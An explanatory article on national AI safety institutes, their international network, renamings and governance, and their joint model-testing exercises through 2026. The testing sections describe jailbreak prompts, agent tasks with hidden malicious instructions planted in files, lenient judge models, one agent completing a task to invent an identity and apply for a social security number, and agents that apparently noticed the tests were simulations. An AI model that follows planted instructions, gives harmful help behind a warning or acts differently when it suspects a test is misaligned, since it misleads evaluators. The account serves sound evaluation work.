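# National AI safety institutes in international governance: their network and who represents a country

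## What is a national AI safety institute?

A national AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments soon followed. Several have since dropped the word "safety" from their names, but the term is still used for all of them. They tend to be small and to employ more researchers and engineers than administrators. They often work together, and ten jurisdictions have joined theirs in a network, founded in November 2024, that compares testing methods. As a result, measurement specialists now deal regularly with foreign governments on a subject over which presidents and foreign ministries also claim authority, and it is often unclear whom these specialists represent.

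### What the institutes test, and how

AI safety institutes focus mainly on frontier AI models. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 defined these as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). Because this definition depends on the most advanced models of the day, a model can be on the frontier one year and well behind it the next. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 adds a narrower American category, the "covered frontier model" (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Officials set the threshold for this category using classified tests of cyber capability alone, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA)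 decides which models cross it.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The testers pick a danger, write tasks that approximate it, run the model on them and score the results, often by comparison with a skilled person's performance. In May 2024, the British institute (UK AISI) described tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act on their own in ways that people would struggle to control. It also tested whether users could get past the models' safeguards with prompts, which is known as jailbreaking. The institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, since a better prompt or more computing time may bring out an ability that the testers missed.

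Pre-deployment access is a developer's permission for an institute to test a model before its public release, while there is still time to fix a fault or hold the model back. The American institute signed agreements on research and testing with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Anthropic had already let UK AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the American institute received the results. The text of the 2026 order goes further by directing officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

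An institute can test some models without the developer's permission. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download and test it. This is how an American government laboratory can examine Chinese models whose developers have no obligation to it. However, such tests usually start after the model is already in circulation.

### Three functions and a missing power

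Araujo and colleagues sort the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation, and evaluations are central to all three. Research covers the evaluations and the science behind them, which is still at an early stage. For instance, UK AISI has explored "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting.

Work on standards turns findings into guidance that companies and other agencies can follow. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the Commerce Department, and in 2024 it published draft guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models. It is still producing such drafts, including one on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using a model. NIST is taking comments on that draft until 22 February 2027. Writing guidance is different from setting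 official standards, which Britain left to a separate body, the AI Standards Hub, in 2024. Cooperation, the last of the three, includes grants, agreements with companies, summits, and arrangements with foreign institutes.

The first wave of institutes could not demand documents, fine a company or keep a product off the market, as a regulator can. Of the seven bodies that Araujo and colleagues surveyed, only the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, tied its work to regulation. The researchers think it was wise to keep the institutes separate from regulation, because a body that doesn't issue licences can stay small, hire experts quickly and avoid the political fights that regulation brings.

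The drawback is that institutes depend on the companies. Araujo and colleagues argue that being part of government still gives an institute leverage, because a company that refuses access may face tougher rules later. This is plausible, but they had little evidence for it in 2024. Anthropic had cooperated, while press reports claimed that other developers had not given UK AISI the access it wanted, though the institute denied this. In the United States, the implied threat of tougher rules has if anything weakened. The June 2026 order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

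### Bletchley and the first wave

Britain is usually credited with originating this kind of institute. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, the first in a series on AI safety. The United States announced an institute that month, and Japan followed in February 2024.

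Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave. They group them together because all three were governmental, technical and focused on the safety of advanced AI, leaving the rest of AI policy to other offices. The EU's AI Office arrived at about the same time but differed because it had regulatory powers. Singapore and Canada looked similar to the first wave, though there was too little information to be sure. France had a greater interest in innovation and might have been the start of a second wave.

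The institutes in this class differed more than the label suggests. By the autumn of 2024, only Britain's had published substantial evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans and about a dozen staff. Japan's had said that it would do no research and development of its own and would draw on its partners' tests. The study placed Britain and the United States "upstream", where people invent the tests, and Japan "downstream", where people adopt them. That difference has probably lasted better than the study's definition, since two of its three "safety-focused" institutes removed "safety" from their names within eight months of its publication.

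Critics had already complained that the institutes' work was too narrow because it ignored bias and national competitiveness. They also said the institutes duplicated the work of standards bodies and were too close to the industry they tested. Only the complaint about competitiveness seems to have had much effect on later changes, mainly in Washington.

### Seven institutes compared

The table lists seven national institutes. Araujo and colleagues gathered its funding and staff figures in 2024, before South Korea opened its institute (November 2024) and Australia announced one (November 2025). The figures give a rough idea of the institutes' initial scale but not their present strength.

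| Country | Parent body | Legal form | Money and staff, 2024 | Power to compel | Source of model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Part of the ministry | £100 million until 2030; dozens of researchers | None | Voluntary arrangements with developers |
| US | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Centre within an agency | $10 million for 2024/25; about a dozen staff | None | Voluntary agreements; published weights |
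| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Unit of a government agency | Unclear | None | Largely partners' evaluations, as planned in 2024 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | Existing research centre that the state designated | $37 million at set-up in 2022 | None | Voluntary or public |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Unit of a state-funded research institute | – | None | Voluntary or public |
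| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Part of the ministry | C$50 million | None | Probably through the UK and US, on the 2024 assessment |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Part of the ministry | – | None | Voluntary or public |

The table lists the same powers for every institute, but the institutes differ in how close they are to ministers. An official in a British or Australian ministry works in the same department as the people who make policy, while a researcher at a Singaporean university centre or a Korean research institute works in a separate organisation from them.

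An institute's legal basis also matters, and it can be slight, as in the United States. One commerce secretary set up the American institute, and the next remade it by announcement. A June 2026 bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would give it a statutory basis by requiring the Commerce Department to establish it within NIST under another new name, the "Center for AI Security and Innovation".

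### The renamings

Britain was the first to rename its institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept the abbreviation AISI. Ministers said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not deal with freedom of speech. The work changed less than the new name suggests, because UK AISI's tests in 2024 already covered cyberattacks, chemistry, biology and jailbreaks.

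The American change was sharper in tone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a notice from the advocacy group ARI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The old institute had never had the power to limit anyone, so his promise was mainly a statement of attitude.

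Some of the work did change, though. The 2024 goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support coordination. The 2025 goals are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, including possible backdoors and foreign influence, and to have CAISI guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. In line with these goals, NIST has published evaluations of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release that June. The published reports may overstate the share of testing devoted to Chinese models, since tests of American models under private agreements need not be published.

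CAISI remained within NIST and continued to draft guidance and rely on voluntary agreements. The British and American institutes had run a joint pre-deployment test in late 2024, and they worked together again in 2026 under their new names.

The third American name reflects a change in federal terminology. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Federal agencies must now use "super intelligence" and "SI" on their websites and in reports and other non-statutory documents. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so for now "SI" covers exactly the same systems. Trump's reason for the change is that the new term is "much more accurate", Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence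 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. She also found that some agencies were still using the old term. The confusion is understandable, since AI developers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

NIST edited its topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence*, the day after the order. By 12 October news agencies were using the institute's present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The six tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match the 2025 list almost word for word. "SI" replaces "AI", and "NIST staff" replaces the name of the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. A foreign partner that had an understanding with CAISI in August was therefore dealing with a body that had the same tasks in November.

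The body's leadership is less settled than its function. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the institute.

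### Expertise without authority

CAISI's published tasks include representing American interests abroad, and it has the staff to discuss a test with any foreign laboratory. But under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models. The order gives CAISI no role by name, and its parent agency is only one of the offices to be consulted. Like CAISI, the other six institutes have no power over developers, and their governments also leave the larger decisions to other bodies.

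A body can therefore be expert, official and active abroad without having the authority to make commitments on behalf of its country. When UK AISI and its American counterpart agree to test a model together, each can promise its own staff, methods and computing time, but not that its government will delay the model's release, relax an export rule or sign a treaty.

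## How did the institutes form a network, and how is it run?

The first agreements between institutes stayed within these limits. On 1 April 2024, five months after announcing their institutes, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding, which normally creates no legal obligation. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes "intend" to develop a common approach to evaluations, jointly test at least one publicly accessible model, look into exchanging staff, and share information as far as their laws and contracts allow. Two politicians signed the memorandum rather than the heads of the institutes. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), a British minister reported signing it with Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary.

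Other pairs soon made their own arrangements. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank, records a dialogue between the United States and the EU's AI Office on evaluation tools, British partnerships with Canada and France, and signs of future cooperation between the EU and Japan. CSIS considered a multilateral group the logical next step because institutes working in pairs would duplicate research. Ten institutes would also need 45 agreements to cover every pair. The Network has not replaced agreements between pairs. In July 2026 the Canadian and Korean institutes, both already members, signed a memorandum with each other, as Khan (2026) reported in *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement*.

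### The Seoul Statement of Intent

The idea of a network first appeared in an agreed text on 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley summit. Leaders representing ten countries and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which is mostly about science. The leaders wanted their technical methods to be complementary and "interoperable", meaning that one institute could use another's tests and results. They listed steps that "may" help, including sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building evaluations together.

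The leaders mentioned the network in only one sentence, near the end, where they expressed a "shared ambition" to develop one "among key partners". They did not name the partners, set a date or describe an organisation. Raimondo announced the launch of the Network at the same summit, so some accounts date it from May 2024. The members date it from November, when their institutes first met.

### Who signed and who joined

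The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) published the first official list of members in September 2024, in a press release announcing the Network's first meeting. The list differed from the list of Seoul signatories in three places.

| Country or bloc | Endorsed the Seoul Statement | Member of the Network | Body that takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
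| Canada | Yes | Yes | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | AI Office of the European Commission |
| France | Yes | Yes | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) |
| Germany | Yes | No | None; takes part only through the EU |
| Italy | Yes | No | None; takes part only through the EU |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
| Kenya | No | Yes | No institute named |
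| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Singapore AI Safety Institute |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Korean AI Safety Institute |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | UK AISI |
| United States | Yes | Yes | US AI Safety Institute, from June 2025 CAISI and now CAISSI |

Germany and Italy have no seats of their own, but Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) note in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that both countries take part through the EU's membership. Being in the EU doesn't fully explain why they lack seats, because France is also in the EU and has one.

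Kenya did not endorse the Statement of Intent, but the next day its minister joined a much larger group in a separate, more general text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024, archived in "The World and Japan" Database).

Four months later, Kenya was on the American list. Neither the United States nor the other members published a reason. Membership cannot have required an institute, since CSIS observed that autumn that neither Kenya nor Australia had said whether it would set one up. Kenya was more likely included to broaden the group, which would otherwise have had no African member and no developing country. Soon afterwards, the members declared that they wanted countries "at all stages of development" to share the benefits of AI.

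### San Francisco and the mission statement

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The ten members agreed on a mission statement, which the Canadian ministry ISED has published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The statement opens in the name of "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", which described themselves as technical organisations, whereas the Seoul text was in the name of world leaders.

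The members called the Network a "forum" and chose four areas of work, listed in a fact sheet that NIST issued for the launch: research on AI safety, good practice in testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and including other countries by sharing information. The American institute became the first chair. The members left governance, structure and the frequency of meetings for discussion at the event, and no rules on these matters have appeared since.

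### From an empty chair to a coordinator

The members met again in Paris in February 2025, during the AI Action Summit, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*. The United States chaired the Network by then, but soon had nobody in the role. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the American institute under President Biden, left after President Trump took office, and the US government did not replace her in the Network.

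The vacancy lasted until July, when the institutes' directors met in Vancouver alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). There they elected Oliver Ilott, the director of UK AISI, to take over in November, according to *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair* (Goo, 2025). That article gives the wrong month for the Paris summit, but *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) also describes a British takeover after November.

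Britain eventually received a different title. The members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, with the American institute as host. Afterwards the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and that the UK was now "Network Coordinator". The announcement did not mention a chair. By this time UK AISI had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, so the person the members had elected in July no longer held the post that had qualified him. No public document defines either role, so it is hard to judge whether a coordinator has less authority than a chair.

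The members were due to meet next at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. A week beforehand, they released a list of points they agreed on and questions they had not settled. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reported that they would take up the open questions in India. There seems to be no public account of what they did there. They met in Seoul in July 2026, again alongside ICML. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) traced the new work to the February list but did not mention the meeting in India.

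The Network completed its first guidance document on good practice at the time of the Seoul meeting, which appears to be its most recent. The members said they would next work on evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They have not published a calendar of meetings, but so far they have met roughly every two to six months, nearly always alongside a summit or conference that their staff already had reason to attend.

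### Decisions, money and admission

No charter, voting rule or list of members' duties is public. Just before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues found no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible or for making decisions, and they thought the Network was better understood as a gathering of separate entities than as a single entity. CSIS wrote that the Network made decisions "by default" by consensus, or by letting members opt in to the projects they liked.

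The best evidence of how the network runs in practice is a dispute over its name. Goo reported that in Vancouver the United States and Britain wanted to drop "Safety", while Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep it. The proposal failed for the time being. Since the two best-resourced members could not get their way against three others, the network was probably working by consensus or something close to it. This account may be one-sided, because it comes largely from the head of the Korean institute, whom Yoo relied on and Goo also quoted, and South Korea was one of the objectors.

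The Network had no secretariat in 2024. The British and American institutes organised meetings and circulated information, with help from departments such as the US State Department. Their governments paid for this work. Adan and colleagues suggested a small permanent secretariat made up of Britain, the United States and rotating members, but nothing in the later announcements indicates that one was created. Instead, UK AISI has taken on much of this work as coordinator. It publishes the Network's statements on its website, and in its *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* it committed to leading the drafting of the guidance "in 2026". The phrase may mean that the coordinator role lasts a year, or only that the drafting does. There is no published procedure for choosing a successor.

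The Network also has no common budget. The "more than $11 million" announced in 2024 for research on AI-generated content was the sum of separate pledges by three governments and three private funders, and none of it was for running the Network. The United States pledged $3.8 million through its aid agency, while Australia counted spending by its own science agency. The total includes only one year of a four-year Korean programme.

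An arrangement like this is cheap and quick to set up, and it leaves each government in control of its own staff. It also makes the Network dependent on whichever institute is willing to organise it. When the American chair fell vacant, the Network had no deputy or permanent office to take over, though the joint work continued.

Admission is the least settled matter. In its 2024 announcements, the United States called the members "initial", which suggests that it expected more, but the same ten were listed in July 2026. Adan and colleagues had proposed three tiers. Countries with established institutes would vote, countries at an earlier stage would join working groups without voting, and companies, universities and others could observe. Under that rule, Kenya would probably have started in the second tier. CSIS preferred to keep membership open but require a minimum of expertise from newcomers.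 Both proposals try to address the problem that a larger group would have more legitimacy but would find it harder to do advanced technical work or share sensitive results. The members have not publicly adopted either proposal, so a government that wants to join has no published criteria to meet and no office to apply to.

Membership carries no binding commitments. The Seoul Statement and the mission statement use the verbs "intend", "aim" and "affirm". Kenya may be an example of how light the duties are. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed nine members at the Vancouver meeting, and only Kenya was missing.

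### How the members divide the work

In San Francisco, the members organised their work into three tracks: AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models (large general-purpose models), and risk assessment. The European Commission explained at the time that the testing track aimed for a shared understanding of evaluations that would eventually let members' tests complement one another. The three tracks were still in place in July 2025, when *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes* (Yoo, 2025) previewed the Vancouver meeting.

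Within each track, the institutes with the staff and interest take the lead. American, British and Singaporean experts ran the first joint testing exercise in 2024. In the third, in 2025, Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Australia, which had no institute yet, contributed to both sets of tests through its national science agency, a university institute and two outside organisations. Australia and Canada led the research agenda on AI-generated content.

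CSIS had warned against giving every member an equal share of the work, because some were not ready for it, and the members seem to have reached the same conclusion. The pattern continued in 2026, when the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France each wrote a paper on one of the open questions from February. This way of working lets a small institute shape a subject it knows well, but members with few specialists have little influence on the methods, even if they have an equal say in the decisions.

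### Why "safety" left the name

The two common explanations for the December 2025 name change are that the members retreated from safety under American pressure and that the new name describes what they had been doing all along.

Political events that year support the case for pressure. In Paris in February, Vice President JD Vance told other leaders that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. A month later NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, and in June the American institute was renamed without the word "safety". *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, published by GMF, a think tank on transatlantic relations, describes these events as the background to European fears of an American withdrawal. An earlier analysis, published in 2025 on the legal website Lawfare, described a wider shift among democracies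 from the risks of AI to its benefits. It named the Trump administration's influence as the main cause, along with geopolitical rivalry and pressure from industry.

All this makes American pressure plausible, but the evidence about the Network itself points at least as much to British pressure. Britain had renamed its institute four months before the United States did. In Vancouver, each country proposed the word from its own institute's new name, "Security" for Britain and "Standards" for the United States. *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the members agreed on a new name after "UK-led calls" to drop the old one. The published accounts do not establish whether Britain wanted a name that would keep the United States in the group or had its own reasons for the change. The result looks like a compromise, since neither country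 got its word.

The third explanation is the official one. The British government spoke of a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, found the same word in a draft document the day before. A re-focus presumably means some change in what the network does, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing changed.

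The 2024 mission statement gives some support to the claim of continuity. Two of its four areas of work were testing and interpreting tests. The first joint exercise covered general academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages, none of which tested whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The argument from trust also predates the new name. In 2024 Kelly defended her institute by saying that "safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation". Britain's AI minister made much the same case for the renamed Network, but started from trust and left out safety.

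The mission statement covered more than measurement. It called for a common understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations", and two of the three original tracks dealt with AI-generated content and risk assessment. The output since San Diego has been narrower. Of the eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026, seven concern how to plan, run and report an evaluation, and the eighth is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures. The members listed as an open question whether an evaluation should rest on a theory of how a model could cause real-world harm, which had been an important issue in the risk assessment track.

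The new name therefore describes the testing track well, but not the Network's original purpose. The institutes ran cybersecurity tests together in 2025 and chose agents as their next subject, so it is too strong to say that they retreated from studying dangerous abilities. "Retreat" is a reasonable description of the change in their common agenda, which now covers how to measure a model in much more detail than what to do about the results.

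Governments with different aims may also find a narrower agenda easier to share. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the agency's own institute with founding the Network and says the institute takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The British government describes the Network as a way to build public trust in AI. The two governments could still agree that an evaluation needs a clear objective and that its results should include estimates of uncertainty.

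## What have the institutes produced together?

The members' agreement on how to measure AI draws on three joint testing exercises, in which several institutes ran agreed tests on the same models and compared methods and results. They published the exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) looked for later exercises up to October 2026 and found none. In 2026 the Network added a list of agreed principles and a guidance document.

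The scores from the exercises are out of date, since the named models date from 2024 and newer ones are far more capable. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the institutes warned readers not to infer from the results that any system was unsafe or fit for release. The institutes ran the exercises mainly to find out why competent testers get different results.

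| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages); UK (cybersecurity) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks); UK (cybersecurity) |
| Other members that ran models | None documented | Australia | Australia, EU, France, South Korea |
| Members with other roles | Unnamed | Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, US | Canada, Japan, Kenya |
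| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Four, unnamed |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | Maths, reading, general knowledge | Up to 699 prompts per language; two sets of cyber tasks | 156 agent tasks per language; 119 cyber tasks |

### One model, three scores

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model with public weights. All three ran two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that cannot be answered from the passage, to see whether the model invents an answer. The institutes knew both were probably too easy to separate good models, but this mattered little because they were studying the testing process. The American institute also ran a general knowledge test in 14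 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

On the maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the American institute measured a score of 96.4% and the British 94.8%, but Singapore's measured only 89.9%. The teams then shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much they allowed the model to write. Either difference can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong, for instance if the model reaches the limit before it states its answer. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2%.

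The gap was larger on the reading test, and this time nobody had made a mistake. Each score combines the share of the correct answer that the model gave with the share of the model's answer that was correct.

| Institute | Worked examples | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

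The American team had spent extra time improving its prompt, so its score is closer to the best the model could do, while the British score is closer to what a user would get from a plain question. Both are legitimate things to measure. But if a government had set a legal threshold at 80, the same model would have been above it in the American test and below it in the British and Singaporean tests.

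### Ten languages and a lenient judge

The second exercise added two more sources of disagreement, translation and grading. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore's institute tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on them. A third model, the "judge model", marked each answer as acceptable or not, and then people who knew the language marked it again. Where the marks differed, the human one counted.

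On average, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. But on privacy, one model did about 14 percentage points worse in English than in its best language.

The judge model was less reliable than the institutes wanted. It disagreed with people more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese. In the Japanese institute's figures, the judge model rejected 41 of one model's 400 answers, while people rejected the same 41 and another 40. That model's answers were therefore acceptable 90% of the time according to the judge model, but 80% according to people. For the other model, the figures were 97% and 93%.

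The judge model and the human graders disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. The judge model often treated the warning as enough. The human graders could see the judge model's verdicts and knew which model had written each answer, which may have influenced them. The Japanese team recommended hiding both in future.

Translation sometimes changed the test. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word meaning "copy", which sounds innocent. Canadian graders pointed out that a request for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested copyright, because the copyright had expired in Canada. The models also sometimes replied in a different language from the prompt. In one set of Japanese tests, 62% of a model's answers were in English, so it is debatable what those tests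 measured.

A smaller part of the exercise, led by Britain, tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks, some translated into Japanese and Korean. The published summary gives no scores. The main lesson was that agreeing on prompts beforehand and all using UK AISI's Inspect software saved the institutes much of the time they had spent reconciling results in the first exercise.

### Testing agents

By July 2025 the institutes had moved on to testing agents. The United States did not take part, although the testers used its institute's version of one benchmark. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore gave two models simulated tools, such as email or banking functions, and three kinds of task. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but the agent would come across a hidden malicious instruction while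 doing them, for example in a file. The rest were not malicious but were vague or risky, such as a request to post a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. Two judge models and human graders assessed every step the agent took, because an agent can start on something harmful and still end with a harmless result.

The first model passed 46% of the tasks on average across languages and the second 23%. The best results in the previous exercise had been around 99%, and Seah and colleagues cautiously suggest that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots. But the pass rate is a poor measure of safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or was not skilled enough to complete it. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution.

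Some agents also seemed to notice that the situation was not real. When asked to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number, one agent complied but described the task as an exercise and advised using such simulations responsibly. It is hard to know what that agent would have done with real tools.

Grading was harder than in the previous exercise. The two judge models' verdicts differed from human graders' on about 23% and 28% of tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, and tended to differ most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. This time the organisers kept the judge models' verdicts off the main grading sheet, as the Japanese team had suggested.

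In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two other models 119 hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. Three results are useful to anyone who designs such a test:

- **Attempts.** On 45 of the 79 puzzles in one benchmark, one of the models succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A single attempt would have been partly a matter of luck. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.
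- **Length.** Doubling the amount of text that a model could process and produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), brought almost no extra successes. The institutes warned that this might not hold for more capable models.
- **Faulty equipment.** The models ran into bugs in the test computers on 13–40% of the puzzles that they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

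They also varied the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues report that a higher temperature hurt the model labelled E but not the one labelled F. UK AISI's summary reverses the two. The full report is probably right, since it contains the statistical analysis.

### Britain and America test unreleased models

In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested two models before deployment, separately from the Network. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and named both models in the published reports. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, and for Claude also the strength of its safeguards.

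In the Network's exercises, most of the models had public weights, the tests were largely public, and the later reports did not say which model got which score, so developers had little to gain or lose. The two-country tests required the developers' permission and examined what a particular new model could do, a question the Network avoided. Each institute also used its own tests, so the results complemented each other but were less useful for checking whether two institutes would get the same score.

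This kind of work needs more trust than the Network's exercises, because the testers handle unreleased products and sometimes secret tests, and it would be difficult to extend to ten members. Britain and the United States have also kept working together on methods, and in 2026 they published a joint paper on how to analyse evaluation logs.

### What the members agreed in February 2026

Most of the eight principles in the February 2026 consensus match a problem that the institutes had already met in the joint exercises.

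| Principle | What evaluators should do | Related experience |
|---|---|---|
| Clear objectives | Decide what the evaluation is for before designing it, and say so in the report | Graders disagreed about whether some agent tasks were malicious |
| Transparency | Explain methods and choices so that others can repeat the work | Shared code and logs explained the gap in maths scores |
| Suitable settings | Measure a model's best performance or its everyday performance, depending on the objective | Different prompts gave reading scores from 73.3 to 82.7 |
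| Quality checks | Check the design and the results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited | Faulty test computers may have lowered cyber scores |
| Separate reporting | Describe each evaluation on its own, including the effort made to bring out the model's abilities | A single pass rate for agents mixed several risks |
| Readable findings | Make the main results clear to non-specialists, but keep the technical detail | – |
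| Validity | Estimate uncertainty and make tests resemble real use | Some agents noticed the simulation |
| Languages and cultures | Consider how performance and safeguards vary between them | Safeguards and judge models were uneven across languages |

NIST noted that the consensus, which also drew on the exercises, reflected much of its own institute's work, including draft guidance on automated benchmarks that it had recently released for comment. The principles are sensible and hard to object to, which probably helped ten governments agree on them. They don't set a minimum number of attempts, an acceptable level of uncertainty or a maximum error rate for judge models.

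The members left open whether an evaluation needs a theory of harm, along with four other questions. One was how flexible a standard report template should be. The papers by the French, Canadian and Singaporean institutes, which UK AISI summarised in July, address the other three. France's institute considers what to test first when money and time are short, and recommends starting from the decision that the results will inform and running light tests before expensive ones. Canada's institute considers what to publish, and argues for as much openness as possible, except for details that could help someone misuse a model or train one to pass the test. Singapore's institute considers how to test a whole AI system, such as a customer service assistant with its own data and tools, and suggests realistic test environments and a mix of human and automated grading. The Network has not adopted these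 views as common positions.

### The July 2026 guidance

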